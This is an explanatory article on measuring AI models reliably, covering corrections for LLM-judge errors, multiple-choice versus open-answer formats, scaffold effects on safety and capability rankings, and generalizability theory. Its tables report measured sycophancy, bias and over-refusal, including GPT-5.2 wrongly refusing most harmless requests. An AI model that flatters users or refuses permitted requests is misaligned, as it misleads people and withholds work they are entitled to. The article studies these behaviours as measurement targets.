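α = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models used as judges. The correction gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for system B, which removes the false gap between them.

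Estimating the judge's error rates requires human labels. In the procedure that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes, human experts label a sample of responses and the judge marks the same sample. The estimated TPR is the share of responses labelled harmful by the experts that the judge also flagged, and the estimated FPR is the share of those labelled harmless that it flagged.

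To compare systems, testers need such a sample from each one. Pooling the labels and using one pair of error rates for every system is cheaper, but it can widen a false gap. In the example, the pooled rates would be a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23. The corrected scores would be 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to 23. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, which is less than 1, so it enlarges any gap caused by differences in judge error that it fails to remove.

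*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real models. The test measured biology knowledge, so "positive" here means a correct answer. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B according to the answer key. The judge, Mistral Large, could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a TPR − FPR of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

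| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction shared by both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction put the weaker model far ahead, and the true value fell well outside its interval. Separate corrections avoided this false confidence, but their interval was too wide to be useful. The last method, PPI++, takes the share of correct answers in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's marks on the whole test and on the sample. The adjustment shrinks as the judge gets worse, so with a poor judge the estimate depends mainly on the human labels. Here PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated the lead. Fiedler treats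 a low TPR − FPR, or a clear difference in it between models, as a warning against trusting any of these estimates.

Correcting adequately for a judge's errors takes many expert labels. Suppose testers collect 1,000 responses each from systems A and B, and experts label a further 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses from each. The 95% interval for the corrected gap would extend about 15 points either side of zero, compared with about 4 if the judge were perfect. A correction can therefore show that an apparent lead is false without showing which of two close systems is safer.

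The labelled sample must also resemble the responses that the judge marks in the main test. Maple and colleagues report that their judge missed 16.4% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones, and they warn that such errors may not cancel between systems. A judge with those error rates would flag about 37.9% of responses if none were harmful, and more if some were. In the main run, it flagged only 18.65% of responses to attacks and 11.08% of responses to plain requests. Correcting the figure for attacks using those error rates gives an impossible harmful response rate of −42%. The judge must have wrongly flagged safe responses much less often in the main run, perhaps because more of them were plain refusals, which are easy to mark.

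Human labels also contain errors. Nine reviewers labelled a first set of 40 responses for Maple and colleagues. Their reliability was high on the final verdict (0.88) but lower on the two judgments behind it: whether a response treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable (0.54) and whether it gave practical help (0.63). Only one reviewer labelled each of the remaining 819 responses.

### Multiple choice against open answers

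The choice of format can affect models differently, even in multiple-choice tests, where software can mark answers against a key without a judge. Gringras tested this with 220 items, each written in two versions, one with answer options and one without. Seventy items were on sycophancy, 60 on social bias (from BBQ), 30 from TruthfulQA, 50 on general knowledge and 10 on facts about AI. Five models answered both versions in two set-ups, once directly and once through a scaffold that sent the whole question in three separate calls and combined the answers, which produced 4,400 records. The percentages below combine the two set-ups, and higher is safer.

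| Model | Sycophancy, multiple choice | Sycophancy, open answers | Bias, multiple choice | Bias, open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | 90.0% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | 95.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 | 15.0% | 29.3% | 94.2% | 97.5% |

On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 leads Opus by 15 points in multiple choice but trails it by 15 in open answers, where Mistral also overtakes DeepSeek. With only 70 items, each of those 15-point leads has a margin of error of roughly 16 points, so neither is reliable by itself. GPT-5.2's lead in multiple choice is especially doubtful, because Opus was ahead on the 500 multiple-choice sycophancy questions in Gringras's main study. Switching to open answers raised Opus's score by 33 points and GPT-5.2's by 3. That 30-point difference is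 better supported, with a margin of error of about 22 points.

Models' bias scores differ much less on open questions than on multiple-choice ones. The gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 6.7 points to 2.5, which is equivalent to three of the 120 open answers each model gave. GPT-5.2 moves from last place to a tie for third. Someone who published only the multiple-choice results could report a clear ranking that hardly exists in the open answers.

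Gringras changed the marking along with the format, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. Software extracted the letter from multiple-choice answers, while a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the open ones. Opus may flatter users less when it is not offered an agreeable option, or the judge may have marked Opus's writing style more leniently, or both.

The checks on the judge are consistent with either explanation. Another language model reviewed 30 of the open answers on bias and found none that the judge had wrongly passed. But a clean sample of 30 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%, which is larger than the average gain on bias of 4.8 points. On general knowledge, scores fell from 85.4% in multiple choice to 76.2% in open answers, so the judge was not lenient with everything. This is weak evidence about the safety items, though, because Gringras gave the judge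 separate instructions for each benchmark and some of the open knowledge questions lacked information that the options had supplied. Gringras acknowledges that a stronger check would be for people to mark the open answers without knowing which model wrote them.

### When only the marking changes

In two other cases, marking can be examined separately from format. An earlier version of Gringras's paper used a keyword-based classifier to detect refusals by their typical wording. Gringras later had Gemini 3 Flash judge the responses. The two methods agreed poorly across 11,622 responses, with a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

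Relying on the keyword classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of the paper's five exploratory findings. The measured rate of information leaking through a scaffold's sub-calls was 39.3% with the classifier and 4.4% with the newer judge. On borderline requests, DeepSeek showed a 14.2-point drop with the classifier but a 3.6-point rise with the judge. Gringras explains that the classifier tends to misclassify long-winded reasoning as partial compliance, so its errors grow when a scaffold makes a model wordier. The judge can also make mistakes, but a second judge, Opus 4.6, agreed with it on 95% of the labels that Gringras could match.

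The clearest case of marking alone changing ranks comes from mathematics. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company, which hosts openly available AI models, re-evaluated all 3,751 models on its leaderboard. The leaderboard was widely used at the time, but Hugging Face has since archived it. One of its tests had 1,324 hard mathematics problems. The old marking software looked for the answer in a fixed closing sentence and often gave no credit for a correct answer in another form, such as 0.333333 instead of 1/3.

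With better marking software, the average model was credited with solving 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 points. The gains were uneven, so the rankings changed. DeepSeek models usually put the final answer in a box, which the old software could not read, and their scores almost tripled. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. The top 20 in mathematics looked very different, with Nvidia's AceMath models now dominating. Some models rose 200 places or more on the overall leaderboard, though the top four kept their places.

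The old scores measured whether a model could both solve a problem and present the answer as instructed. A company whose own software reads the answers might need exactly that. But most people would have read the ranking as a measure of mathematical ability, and as such it penalised some families of models for the way they usually presented answers.

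## How much does an agent's safety score depend on its scaffold?

Even with fair questions and accurate marking, a score depends on the software between the question and the model. Testers often prompt a model directly, but many products run it inside a scaffold that splits the question up, adds tools or sends the first answer back for revision. Adding a scaffold can change the ranking only if it shifts different models' scores by different amounts, an effect called the model–scaffold interaction.

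### Four ways to ask one question

Gringras ran six models in four set-ups. An invented item in the style of BBQ, a test of social bias, can illustrate how the set-ups differ. A 70-year-old and a 25-year-old shared a taxi, and the question is which of them could not work the payment app. The options are the older passenger, the younger passenger and "cannot be determined". The last is correct because the passage doesn't indicate which person it was.

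With direct prompting, the model receives the instructions, the passage and the options in a single call, and software reads the chosen letter from its reply.

In a ReAct loop, the model writes a thought, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats these steps for up to five rounds. Gringras provided a calculator, a scratchpad and a search tool that covered only the text of the prompt. The loop called the model again only after it had used a tool, which happened in 3,517 of 14,441 logged runs (about 24%). The other runs amounted to direct prompting with different instructions.

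In the multi-agent set-up, the model first answers the taxi question. A second call to the same model, instructed to act as a critic, checks the answer for bias, flattery, factual errors and unsafe content. The first agent can then revise its answer once.

Map-reduce delegation splits each test item across several model calls. The first call reads the whole item and breaks it into sub-questions, such as "Who could not work the payment app?" Separate calls, the workers, each answer one sub-question without the rest of the item. A final call, the reducer, receives the original item, its answer options and the workers' answers, and picks a letter. The worker given the payment app question has neither the passage nor the "cannot be determined" option, so it may guess, and the reducer may adopt the guess.

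### Small average effects that hide large ones

Gringras pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data so that nobody could pick a favourable analysis afterwards. The plan treated an average change of less than two points either way as no practical difference. Gringras departed from the plan by adding the sycophancy benchmark after discovering that the original items tested factual knowledge, adding Mistral Large 2 to the five planned models, and replacing the main statistical model.

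Six models answered 2,617 items in each of four set-ups, giving 62,808 responses. Gringras removed 2,696, mostly the sycophancy answers from the wrong version of Gemini, and analysed the remaining 60,112.

| Set-up | Safe responses | Change from direct, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Multi-agent critic | 75.0% | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
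| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 |

The first two scaffolds had a detectable effect, but it was too small to matter by the study's margin. Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 items.

Map-reduce's average loss of 7.3 points depends on the mix of benchmarks. Map-reduce lowered scores by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA and by about 8 on BBQ, left sycophancy almost unchanged, and raised scores by 8.4 points on the refusal questions. With equal weight on each benchmark, the average loss would be a little under 5 points. Higher scores on the refusal questions also don't necessarily mean a safer model. Three quarters of those 500 requests are harmless, so a model that refuses less tends to score higher. GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 57.1% of harmless requests when prompted directly and 37.1% under map-reduce, but Llama 4's refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 94.4%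 to 83.2%.

The critic's average of −0.8 also combines larger changes in opposite directions. With a critic, models did 4.1 points better on TruthfulQA and 2.1 points better on sycophancy, but their accuracy on the BBQ questions whose passages contain the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%.

Averaging across models also hides large changes in individual models. On sycophancy, the mean change under map-reduce was +0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2% while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 by 6.5 points when prompted directly and trailed it by 13.6 points under map-reduce. With about 500 items per model, the margin of error on such a gap is roughly 6 points, so the first gap barely exceeds it and the second is well beyond it.

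This may be partly because Llama 4 had little room to fall. The gap between the best and worst models' sycophancy scores shrank from 38 points to 16, which would happen if the scaffold scrambled some answers and pushed every model's score towards the middle. Opus tended to repeat the user's politics and opinions in its sub-questions, which may also have contributed.

### The missing answer options

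Gringras recorded every call in 150 map-reduce runs to find out what the workers received. Answer options appeared in half of the original prompts and half of the reducer's prompts, but in only 8 of the 423 worker prompts. Gringras then built a version of the scaffold that adds the options to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them, and tested it on 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA items.

| Model | Safe answers out of 200, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
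|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across all five models, including the options recovered 103 of the 173 safe answers lost under map-reduce, or about 60%. The shares for individual models are much less certain. For example, GPT-5.2's 95% interval runs from 4% to 67%. The added note also changed the prompt, so the options may not explain the whole recovery. Even so, much of the apparent loss of safety on these two benchmarks probably came from asking the workers a different question.

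Knowing that an agent uses a "map-reduce" scaffold is not enough to predict its score. On 50 BBQ items with DeepSeek, Gringras's version lowered accuracy by 28 points, while the map-reduce chain in LangChain, a widely used toolkit, lowered it by 4. LangChain's version gives the workers the original question. Fifty items is a small sample, but 24 points is a large difference between two scaffolds with the same name.

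The wording of a scaffold's instructions also affects scores. Gringras fixed the number of calls at four and varied only their instructions, using 300 BBQ items. With neutral instructions, each model's accuracy differed by less than 4 points from its result with direct prompting. With instructions to hunt aggressively for bias, all six models became less accurate, with Opus falling by 2.3 points and Mistral by 22.0. Many of the new errors were overly cautious. On questions whose passages contained the answer, the share of "unknown" responses rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 7.6 points to 27.3.

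### What happens to the order

Five of the six models were tested on all four benchmarks. Adding each model's published change to its direct score gives the following percentages, with ranks in brackets.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 85.2 (1) | 83.2 (1) | 83.9 (1) | 69.7 (1) |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 (2) | 72.6 (2) | 69.5 (4) | 66.5 (4) |
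| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 (3) | 70.1 (4) | 69.0 (5) | 66.8 (3) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 (4) | 71.2 (3) | 70.8 (2=) | 55.1 (5) |
| Llama 4 | 67.0 (5) | 69.4 (5) | 70.8 (2=) | 67.9 (2) |

Llama 4 ranked last when prompted directly, tied for second when a critic was added, and ranked second under map-reduce. The critic had a negligible average effect, but it changed the ranking everywhere below first place because GPT-5.2 and Mistral each lost 3.9 points while Llama 4 gained 3.8.

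Most of these ranks are less certain than they look. Each percentage is based on roughly 2,500 to 2,600 answers, so the margin of error on a gap between two models is about 2.6 points if we treat the answers as independent. With a critic, second and fifth place are only 1.8 points apart, which is too close to establish an order among those four models. Under map-reduce, Llama 4 is 1.8 points behind Opus, 1.1 ahead of Mistral and 1.4 ahead of GPT-5.2, all within the margin of error. The data support the claim that Llama 4 is no longer last, but not that it is second.

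The evidence that scaffolds change the gaps between models is stronger than the evidence that they change the rankings. Llama 4 trailed GPT-5.2 by 6.4 points when prompted directly and led it by 1.4 under map-reduce, a swing of 7.8 points with a margin of error of about 3.7. Only one pair of models, DeepSeek and Llama 4, switched order with both leads larger than their margins of error. DeepSeek led by 3.2 points when prompted directly and trailed by 12.8 under map-reduce. The 3.2-point lead would not remain statistically significant after a correction for the ten possible pairs.

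Opus comes first in every column, by more than 10 points in three of them, and its lead is narrow only under map-reduce. Gringras built the testing software mainly with the help of Opus 4.6, so the software could favour Opus in small ways that are hard to detect. Excluding Opus reduces the average loss under map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6, so the main finding does not depend on it.

### Agents with real tools

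None of the models in that experiment could browse the web, run code or change anything outside the conversation. There is less evidence about the safety of agents that can do these things. Gringras cites a test by Yin and colleagues, with 750 tasks for agents acting in physical settings, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. Most controlled comparisons of scaffolds measure capability, meaning how many tasks the agent completes. They show whether changing the scaffold can greatly change the same model's results, though not which agent is safer.

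The most carefully designed of these comparisons is Starace (2026), *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, a pre-registered study of five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was a ReAct loop, another wrote a complete plan before carrying it out, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that could send work back.

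On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap is the study's largest and one of its least certain. A fault in the connection to Anthropic's models made some attempts fail, mostly in the two more structured scaffolds. Excluding these attempts gives the 28-point gap, while counting them as wrong reduces it to 14 points. Neither rule is clearly right. The fault occurred when a model fetched a web page, so excluding the failures may remove some of the harder attempts. The ReAct loop also had a different web tool and no text editor, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loop's structure.

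The fault did not affect Google's and OpenAI's models, so they are a cleaner test of whether the scaffold changes the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% on the harder questions when it planned first, against 82.2% for GPT-5.5. The published differences between scaffolds imply that GPT-5.5 was ahead in the ReAct loop, by about 76% to 69%, and with the planner, actor and rater, by about 78% to 75%. The plan-first and planner-actor-rater scaffolds had identical tools, so the tools cannot explain the reversal between them, but chance could, because there were only 86 questions at this level.

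Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. The results for Anthropic's three models fit this prediction on the easier questions, once failed attempts are excluded. But Opus, the strongest of the three, gained the most from structure on the harder questions.

τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, supplies more dramatic numbers from fewer tasks. An agent handles requests from a simulated customer, and the scoring software checks whether the shop's database ends up in the right state. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026), three models each attempted the same 15 tasks in all four scaffolds that come with the benchmark. GPT-4o completed 66.7% in one scaffold and 40.0% in another. It tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for first place in one scaffold and came last in another.

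Each task is worth 6.7 points, so GPT-4o's best and worst scores differ by only four tasks. None of the differences between a model's best and worst scaffolds was statistically significant. When Zhang and colleagues reran one combination of model and scaffold unchanged, its score rose from 73.3% to 86.7%, half the largest difference between scaffolds. Sonnet ranked first or tied for first in all four scaffolds. The comparison is stronger evidence that 15 tasks are too few than that scaffolds change how models rank.

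The largest reversal occurred on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard had ranked models on it with a common scaffold, CORE-Agent, so that only the model varied. Then Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, told the leaderboard's team that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold. The team checked his results and published them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

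| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 went from first of these four models to last, and Opus 4.5 went from third to first. The benchmark has only 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's loss of almost 10 points may be noise, but Opus 4.5's gain of 36 points is too large to be noise. Opus 4.5's score later rose to 95%, but that increase came from correcting the marking and removing one impossible task, so it should not count as an effect of the scaffold.

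### Tests that found little difference

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, got a very different result in February 2026 with the same model and commercial scaffold. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sceptics had suggested that METR's plain scaffolds held models back, so a METR researcher measured the time horizons of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, and compared them with the results from METR's own scaffolds.

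The researcher tested the differences by resampling the data many times. Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%. In Triframe, parallel copies of the model propose and rate each action. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) barely changed its result.

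There were a few technical problems, but the researcher read the records of tasks where the commercial scaffolds did unusually badly and re-scored answers that the software had wrongly rejected. Judging from the records, these products may have gained nothing because people usually supervise them, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its to-do list to the end even after discovering that the plan was poor.

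This is good evidence against a large, general advantage for commercial scaffolds. It is weaker evidence that scaffolds hardly matter, because a difference can be sizeable without being statistically significant. The researcher thought that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex was unlikely to more than double the time horizon, but a smaller gain could still be substantial. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe. If that holds up, the better scaffold depends on the model, and a ranking that ran both models in ReAct would favour Opus.

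The other apparent counter-evidence is *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which covers eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. It reports that rankings stay stable when the scaffold changes, with a rank correlation of 0.92 and about 90% of agent pairs keeping their order. Starace cites this finding.

Ndzomga, however, wanted to save money by running fewer tasks. Ndzomga chose a subset of tasks using agents from all scaffolds but one, then checked whether that subset ranked the agents in the remaining scaffold in the same order as the full benchmark did. Both rankings came from runs in the same scaffold. Suppose model A beats model B in one scaffold and loses to it in another. A good subset would reproduce both results, so its rankings would correlate perfectly with the full benchmark's even though changing the scaffold reversed the order.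 The subset was also part of the full benchmark, which raises the correlation further. The result is useful for making a leaderboard cheaper, but it does not show that a ranking made in one scaffold holds in another.

Gringras's own data provides better evidence that model rankings are stable. Only Mistral and DeepSeek swapped places when the setup changed from direct prompting to ReAct, and the gap between them in each setup was about the size of the margin of error or smaller.

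### Why the results disagree

The conflict between CORE-Bench and METR is the most informative because both tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The CORE-Bench team suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, but if that were the whole explanation, METR should also have seen a gain. Each result is a difference between two scaffolds, so CORE-Bench's 36-point gain could mean that Claude Code is very good or that CORE-Agent suits Opus 4.5 badly. The team also suggested that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, may now hinder stronger ones. METR's ReAct loop is much simpler, which is consistent with this second explanation. However, the tasks also differ, so these two results alone can't show why the gains differ. Running Opus 4.5 in METR's ReAct scaffold on CORE-Bench would help show whether the cause is a poor scaffold or an unusual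 set of tasks.

Training for a particular scaffold seems to matter in some cases. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested four open coding models in four scaffolds on the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified. They also tested the two base models that these four were trained from.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERA-32B | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
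| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |

In OpenHands, the scaffold that open developers most often use to collect training data, the four trained models score within 4.5 points of one another. In the other three scaffolds they are 17 to 27 points apart, and the leader changes. SERA-32B ranks first of the four in OpenHands but last in Claude Code. Others had already published the OpenHands scores for these four models, so small differences in testing may contribute to these changes, but they could hardly account for 20 points.

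Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the trained models' wider spread in scores to training, because the base models' scores vary by fewer points. But the base models start with lower scores, so they have fewer points to lose. The base Qwen3-32B loses 72% of its score when moved from OpenHands to mini-swe-agent, more than any of the trained models. The best evidence for their view is that SWE-Lego scores 8.4% in OpenCode, less than half the score of its base model. Training had taught SWE-Lego to call tools in a format that OpenCode could not parse. A leaderboard that used only OpenCode would have ranked a strong coding model last because of its formatting.

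Task type probably also explains some of the disagreement, mainly because it affects how much of the work the scaffold leaves to the model. Zhang and colleagues showed this with their own benchmark, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results itself. With that scaffold, seven models from three providers produced identical files and got perfect accuracy scores. When the researchers left those jobs to the models, four still scored 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 scored zero. Each score is an average of only five runs, and some of the failures came from copying out the records rather than from poor decisions.

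If the scaffold in a safety test blocks every payment until a person approves it, a reckless model and a careful one may get the same score for unauthorised payments, although they would behave very differently without the block.

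## How many scaffolds and tasks does a reliable model ranking need?

If a leaderboard runs every model in the same scaffold, adding tasks will make the ranking more precise for that scaffold, but the models may still rank differently in another scaffold. Before paying for more tests, a tester needs to know how much of the variation in scores comes from the tasks and how much from the scaffold. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational testing in the 1960s, is a way to estimate this.

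### Splitting the variation in scores

*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) introduces the method with an invented writing exam. Students write essays on several topics, and several examiners mark every essay. Marks differ partly because some students write better, but also because a topic suits some students more than others or an examiner likes a particular student's style. The tester estimates the size of each effect as a variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.

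The generalizability coefficient is the share of variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. In Brennan's figures for an essay exam, the variance is 0.25 between students, 0.15 for the match between student and topic, 0.04 for the match between student and examiner, and 0.12 for everything left over. With one essay and one examiner per student, the coefficient is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.12), or 0.45. A second examiner would raise it to 0.52 and a second topic to 0.59, so adding topics should come first.

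Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the method to agent leaderboards, with models in place of students, tasks in place of topics and scaffolds in place of examiners. Their formula for a ranking of models is:

reliability = M ÷ (M + MT/t + MS/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variance between models' scores when each model's score is averaged over all tasks and scaffolds of the kind tested. MT is the variance that arises because some models suit particular tasks. MS, the model–scaffold interaction, is the variance that arises because some models suit particular scaffolds. R is the residual, which covers chance and effects specific to one combination of model, task and scaffold. The test has t tasks and s scaffolds, and every model attempts every task in every scaffold.

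Agents either pass or fail these tasks, so the variances are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. On this scale, the residual variance is always π²/3, about 3.29. If M is 1, a model one standard deviation above average has a 73% chance of passing a task that an average model has a 50% chance of passing.

The formula has no term for one scaffold being better than another overall, because a scaffold that raises every model's log-odds by 0.5 doesn't change the gaps between models or their order. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, make the same point about clinical exams, where the error in a ranking comes only from interactions between students and test conditions. If a scaffold instead raises one model by 0.5 and lowers another by 0.5, the gap between them changes by 1, so the formula includes MS. The shared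 effect cancels only if every model runs in the same scaffolds. When one entry uses a good scaffold and another a poor one, the difference between the scaffolds becomes part of the apparent gap between the models.

Scaffolds can have nearly equal average scores whether the interaction between scaffold and model is large or small. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which calls scaffolds "harnesses", compared three coding scaffolds on a set of hard tasks. Their scores averaged over seven models were within 1.5 points of one another, but each scaffold was best for two models, and two scaffolds tied on the seventh. Chance alone could spread the wins that evenly, so a tester has to estimate the interaction rather than count wins.

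### Ten times the tasks, or one more scaffold

Suppose M, MT and MS are all 1 and the residual is 3.29. Three possible tests then have these reliabilities:

50 tasks, one scaffold: 1 ÷ (1 + 1/50 + 1 + 3.29/50) ≈ 0.48

500 tasks, one scaffold: 1 ÷ (1 + 1/500 + 1 + 3.29/500) ≈ 0.50

50 tasks, two scaffolds: 1 ÷ (1 + 1/50 + 1/2 + 3.29/100) ≈ 0.64

With one scaffold, the interaction contributes its full variance of 1 however many tasks there are, so reliability cannot exceed 0.50. A second scaffold halves that contribution and raises the ceiling to 0.67. It also only doubles the number of runs in the original test, while using 500 tasks multiplies it by ten.

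These coefficients are easier to judge when converted to the chance of ordering a pair of models correctly. If the scores follow a bell curve, a ranking with a reliability of 0.48 orders a randomly chosen pair correctly about 74% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.64 does so about 80% of the time. At a reliability of zero, the chance is 50%.

The next table divides a fixed budget of 100 runs per model in different ways, using the same variances.

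| Scaffolds | Tasks | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.78 |

An extra scaffold takes more work than an extra task because somebody has to build it and get it working with every model. Extra scaffolds also help less when the interaction is small. If MS were 0.1 instead of 1, the test with 500 tasks and the test with two scaffolds would do about equally well, at 0.90 and 0.91.

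Reliability also depends on which models are ranked. With the same tasks and scaffold, if the models were half as spread out, M would fall to 0.25 and the reliability of the first test would drop from 0.48 to 0.19. A test that separates strong models from weak ones may therefore fail to separate the leading models.

### Reliable for systems, less so for models

Hardy and colleagues used 22 benchmarks. Nine come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 29,923 runs by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. The same network at different reasoning settings counts as different models. The other 13 benchmarks come from Harbor-Index, which *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes as a set of 82 hard tasks taken from 29 benchmarks. Those 13 serve only to check one later result, so the figures below cover the first nine.

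| Benchmark | Tasks | Model–scaffold pairs | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing papers) | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
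| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using live websites) | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

The same runs rank model–scaffold pairs with a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994, but models with only 0.148 to 0.841. A ranking of pairs is meant to include the benefit of a good or well-matched scaffold, so that benefit counts as a real difference instead of an error. In the worked example, suppose the variance between scaffolds and the variance from scaffolds suiting particular tasks are also 1. With fifty tasks, the reliability would then be 0.97 for pairs and 0.48 for models. A company buying a finished agent can use the ranking of pairs, but one choosing a model for its own scaffold needs the much less reliable ranking of models.

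Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of any of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. USACO and Online-Mind2Web have by far the most tasks but rank models unreliably, while CORE-Bench has only 45 tasks and ranks them most reliably.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely results from two scaffolds agree on the differences between models, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench. These values almost equal the model reliabilities in the table, as the formula predicts if those reliabilities describe a test in one scaffold. If so, adding a second scaffold would raise GAIA's reliability from 0.32 to about 0.48. Reaching 0.75 would take about seven scaffolds on GAIA and about 18 on Online-Mind2Web.

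The high agreement on CORE-Bench is measured across 34 models, many of which differ so much in ability that no scaffold is likely to reverse their order. It is therefore weak evidence that a few strong models from one company will keep their places when the scaffold changes. Opus 4.5, for example, rose from third to first of four Anthropic models on CORE-Bench when it was switched to Claude Code.

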